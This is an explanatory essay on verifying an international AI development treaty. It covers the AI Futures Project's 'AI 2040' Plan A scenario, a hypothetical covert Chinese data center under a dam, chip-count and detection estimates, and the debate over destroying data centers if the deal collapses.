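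Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression and surveillance, and that even well-meaning officials could suppress legitimate research. The harm to research depends heavily on how the rules define forbidden work. A ban on a few named training methods would affect a small group of specialists, while a ban on anything that might make AI more capable could cover statistics, chip design and much of university computer science. Researchers unsure of the boundary would probably also avoid permitted work close to it.

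If AI takes over most of this research, inspectors will have fewer people to interview. However, monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Software at declared sites could examine what users ask a model to do and flag forbidden research, but only on chips that inspectors know about.

For this reason, Scher regards undiscovered data centers as the hardest problem. A partial answer is to review the code of every large training run at declared sites and reject runs that use unfamiliar methods. A team that had secretly discovered a new method could then not use it on the country's biggest clusters without an open breakout, though it could still use it on any chips it had hidden.

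## Scenario studies of a covert program under a treaty

Inspectors may never find every undeclared data center, so a treaty's designers also need to know how much a hidden one could achieve. The most detailed published attempt to work this out is *AI 2040* (July 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes, year by year, a deal between the United States and China called Plan A, and one branch follows a secret Chinese project that breaks the deal. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the nonprofit's message is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

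Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' long interview with Kokotajlo, reports its authors' estimate of a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like it will happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario assumes the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves naturally and cheats when it has a reason to.

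A scenario about a covert program can't show how often treaties fail, because its writers choose what happens, but writing one requires them to make the details consistent. The number of hidden chips has to match the power supply and the speed of the secret research, and that speed determines whether the cheater finishes before everyone else. Readers can then change one number and see whether the outcome changes.

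### How the deal works

In the deal that hardlyworking1 summarizes in *Executive summary*, each country first declares its chips and all new training stops, while the chips continue to serve customers. Training resumes only after long negotiations.

Both governments supervise the few companies that design and make advanced chips, and these companies may ship only to licensed customers. Inspectors use sales records to find older chips, and the AI Futures Project thinks they could trace 98.5 percent of them. The owners move these chips to monitored sites, where the other country's inspectors check the monitoring equipment. Alexander expects engineers to need one or two years to get this equipment ready. The first installations would cost less than $10 billion.

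Companies also have to publish their research. Logs of what the research chips are doing appear on a public website in real time, though customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly audits because a company could do a lot of forbidden work between audits. Rival companies would also read the logs, and they have the expertise to recognize a dangerous experiment and a motive to complain about it.

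Publication also makes it less profitable to discover a better training method, since competitors can copy it immediately. Plan A favors this effect because it would prefer AI to improve mostly through companies adding chips, which a covert program can't copy the way it can copy a published method.

The two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, then stop at roughly the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of AI systems at that level work on making superintelligence safe, which takes until 2040 in the story. Meanwhile, each country builds its new data centers where the other can disable or seize them.

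### A hidden project under a dam

In the cheating branch, the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret data center under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. An author from the AI Futures Project said in an online discussion that the data center has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly ten times today's stock, and companies use half of them for AI research.

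The secret site is therefore 50 times as large as the hidden building in the running example. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it would draw 500 to 750 megawatts, or 2 to 3 percent of the capacity of China's Three Gorges Dam. Newer chips would need less power for the same performance.

The project's supporting analysis also estimates how many chips China could divert if it started a year before the deal and the United States enforced its side competently. It gives an 80 percent chance that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute. A reader quoted the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and an author replied that this figure does not yet allow for detection. It therefore estimates how many chips China might collect, including any that would be detected.

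| Estimate | Share of 200 million | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the diversion range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Project under the dam | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median diversion, before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the diversion range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips that inspectors fail to trace | 1.5% | 3 million |

The dam project is toward the low end, so the branch is not a worst case. The project is also smaller than Epoch AI's median estimate of the chip stock smuggled into China by the end of 2025, though the smuggled chips have many different owners.

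One reader inferred from the story that the covert project would match the best human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader was baffled that it needed more than a decade for work that a racing company would finish in roughly a year. The author replied that progress depends mainly on compute, and the covert project has very little.

Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives a similar result. The project has 1/200 of the world's research compute, so with the same research labor it would advance about 11 times more slowly. But this treats all the world's research chips as one competitor. Compared with a single company that has a fifth of them, the project would be about five times slower. If AI systems did most of the research, the project would fall further behind, because it would also have fewer chips to run them on.

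The branch also assumes that superintelligence requires far more computing power than today's models. With 8-bit numbers, 500,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Another reader pointed out that if a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents have the raw speed of at least 1.5 million brains. Nobody knows how to turn that speed into intelligence as efficiently as the brain does, but if someone found out, the shortage of chips would no longer hold back a covert program.

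The scenario gives the project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, as a reader quotes it on the AI Futures Project's blog. Past weapons programs offer a rough check. Outsiders discovered them at a rate of 11 percent a year, which would expose about 80 percent of projects within 14 years. For the scenario's estimate to hold, the remaining 20 percent must have less than an even chance of advancing fast enough, which seems plausible if compute matters as much as the authors think.

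They think detection is more likely than this calculation suggests. In the story, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because AI has produced reliable lie detectors and better ways of checking computers without exposing private data. One author thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors will exist by then. They think inspectors without these tools would still very likely find a project of this size, but they are less sure.

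According to the scenario, cheating would not be worth attempting. Under the deterrence condition, this is true only for leaders who value success at less than nine times the penalty for failure.

All of this depends on Plan A starting early. It begins about a year before AI can do all the programming for AI research, and one author warns that covert projects would be much more worrying if the plan began later. Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. On that estimate, governments would have to act by the end of 2027.

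### How the limit changes the value of cheating

A small covert program is much less valuable if everyone else's AI keeps improving. One analysis compares what 100,000 hidden chips could do under Plan A and under a long shutdown in which governments also dismantle the chip industry. Under Plan A, the chips would bring little strategic advantage. Under the shutdown, nobody else would be making progress, while the cheater might improve its methods 10-fold to 100-fold in a decade and be a few years from automating AI research by 2040.

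The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose the largest monitored project has 10 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and can grow tenfold by 2040 if the treaty allows it. If methods become 10 to 100 times more efficient, the 100,000 hidden chips could do what 1 to 10 million chips did in 2030.

| Rule after 2030 | Largest monitored project in 2040, at 2030 efficiency | Hidden project, at 2030 efficiency | Likely leader |
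|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored AI keeps advancing | At least 100 million chips | 1–10 million | Monitored project |
| Training stops, chips remain | 10 million chips, with no new training | 1–10 million | Hidden project, until the others restart |
| Governments dismantle the chips | Few or none | 1–10 million | Hidden project, perhaps for years |

In the first row, the monitored project stays ahead even if its methods don't improve. In the second, the hidden project can train for years and overtake models that others trained in months before the halt, but its rivals could switch their chips back to training as soon as they discovered it. In the third, the rivals would first have to rebuild an industry, which one supporter of dismantling thinks would take 10 to 20 years.

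The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is closest to the second row. Its long halt increases the advantage that a hidden stock of chips would give over everyone else's permitted work, so the draft also has to restrict research and require a thorough search for chips.

Plan A has a milder version of the same weakness. From the mid-2030s it holds AI at the level of top human experts, and the pause can last as long as safety remains unsolved. If the covert project would reach superintelligence in 2044, the story's date of 2040 leaves a four-year margin. A longer pause would use up that margin, although the monitored side would have far more chips to respond with once it learned of the project.

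The supporter of dismantling disputes the third row because chips may last only about five years, and a covert program with no factories to supply it can't replace them. If 100,000 chips failed at random after an average of five years, about 14,000 would still work after ten. The supporter also thinks spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding the project. If that means within ten years, the chance is about 11 percent a year, the same as the historical rate.

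A secret superintelligence would also have more trouble conquering a world without advanced computers, because it would have to build robots and weapons from scratch. Other countries would notice these and could bomb them. Under Plan A, huge data centers, robot factories and drone armies already exist, and a cheater might seize them. One author replied that neither Plan A nor a shutdown is obviously safer against covert programs. This seems right, because a shutdown gives the cheater a better chance of leading in AI but fewer ways to use that lead.

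Kokotajlo argues more generally that if a small hidden project with 100,000 chips in a basement could produce superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in months with the chips they own now. Anyone who thinks a treaty is hopeless for that reason should therefore be even more frightened of having no treaty. This is a good argument against carrying on as before, but it shows only that the alternative to Plan A would probably be worse, not that Plan A would work in such a world.

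### If the deal collapses

Plan A keeps covert programs behind by letting the monitored stock of chips grow, but those chips would speed up an open breakout. Kokotajlo gives the example of countries that are a year away from superintelligence when they sign in 2029. If the deal collapsed in 2033, they might be only a month away.

By Greenblatt's formula, ten times as many chips would shorten a year's work to about five weeks if AI systems did the research, because both the experiments and the researchers would run on those chips. If humans still did most of the research, the same work would take a little over four months.

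The proposed remedy, "mutually assured compute destruction", resembles the MAIM proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues but covers only data centers built after the deal. The chips could require a regular code from the rival government and stop working without it. In case someone finds a way around the codes, the United States could also build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each side could seize the other's sites, though the owners would presumably wreck their chips first. Kokotajlo considers this much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centers near Washington. He doesn't insist on Canada or Mongolia and thinks many countries would want the money and influence that come with hosting the data centers.

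After the destruction, both countries would have roughly the computing power they had when they signed, but they would still know everything researchers had published since. If better methods had tripled the value of each chip, the original year of work would take about four months. The project under the dam would also survive, because its chips need no codes and the rival doesn't know where they are. It would be small compared with the remaining declared data centers, though its government could move its secret methods to those too.

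Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modeled intelligence explosions, doubts that governments would carry out the threat to destroy a rival's new data centers. A country that did so would lose its own data centers in return, and by then much of its economy would depend on them. Nuclear retaliation is different, because a country under nuclear attack has little left to lose. If neither side dared to attack, the breakout would go ahead with all the extra chips.

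Kokotajlo agrees that the cost of destroying the data centers would be huge and says it should be, so that governments would do it only to stop something even worse and would handle smaller disputes with tariffs and diplomacy. He concedes that a future American president, persuaded by some real progress in safety, might start building superintelligence and dare other governments to respond. They might decide it would probably turn out fine and do nothing. He thinks even this would be better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare.

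Davidson would rather stop building data centers and let AI methods improve. An open breakout would then be slower, because there would be no enormous stock of chips to use. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but he notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that safer designs may need roughly ten times as much computing. Better public methods would also make a covert program more dangerous, so negotiators have to choose between that risk and the more dangerous open breakout that a larger stock of monitored chips would allow.

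### Political will, leaks and intentions

The scenario deliberately assumes the political will for the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that this leaves out the hardest bargaining. The deal would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably reject those terms. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment.

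Another critic says the authors treat China as a single actor, when a deal could make its citizens richer but weaken Xi Jinping and the people around him. A commenter replied that those leaders would be in much greater danger if the United States reached superintelligence first. This reply works only if the leaders expect to lose the race, and Kokotajlo thinks they probably still believe time is on their side.

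He now thinks the United States should begin by regulating its own companies, for instance by requiring them to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and training. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. It would slow China too, since Chinese developers copy many American ideas. Such a rule needs no agreement with Beijing, but it would not help find a covert program there.

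The AI Futures Project also runs war games on crises like these. Kokotajlo cites them to support his view that options now ruled out can become possible in an emergency, though often too late.

Several readers worry more about algorithms than diplomacy. One expects researchers to find and publish a method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman system, and wants laws against sharing such ideas. The authors reply that Plan A already slows this research, because companies can't keep their discoveries to themselves and regulators can forbid risky work. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has since conceded that most of the slowdown must come from regulators rather than from publication.

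Hiding the results from the public would not solve the problem either. If American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would still learn of a very efficient method, and each could run it in secret. Only fear of the technology would then hold them back. A reader also points out that, according to the transparency plan itself, a cheater could hide some research inside monitored traffic.

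Chip counts are also a poor guide to a government's intentions. Kokotajlo describes a case in which both sides want a deal but China has lost track of its smuggled chips. It can't prove that they aren't in a secret project, and the United States has no reason to take its word. He would therefore either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them, because he thinks it matters more that the Chinese government knows where China's chips are than that the American government does.

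Fully visible work can be ambiguous too. A company might present an experiment as safety research when it is a step toward superintelligence, and an inspector without enough expertise might approve it. One critic imagines an overworked American agency taking months to react to a suspicious Indian model while also handling complaints about bias and a data center that harms fish. The critic doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than half, and would trust governments more to control machines and factories.

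Kokotajlo calls mistakes by regulators his "number one concern". Plan A gives regulators more time, public data and rival companies that will argue against each other, but he accepts that they may still approve something disastrous. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan. He says people who find that risk too high should support a complete shutdown.

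A treaty that slows America down would benefit China even if China kept its word. A reader on the project's blog cites this benefit as a reason China might cheat even if its secret project had little chance of success. But a covert program adds something only if it might win or insure against American cheating, and its discovery could end the deal and with it the American slowdown.
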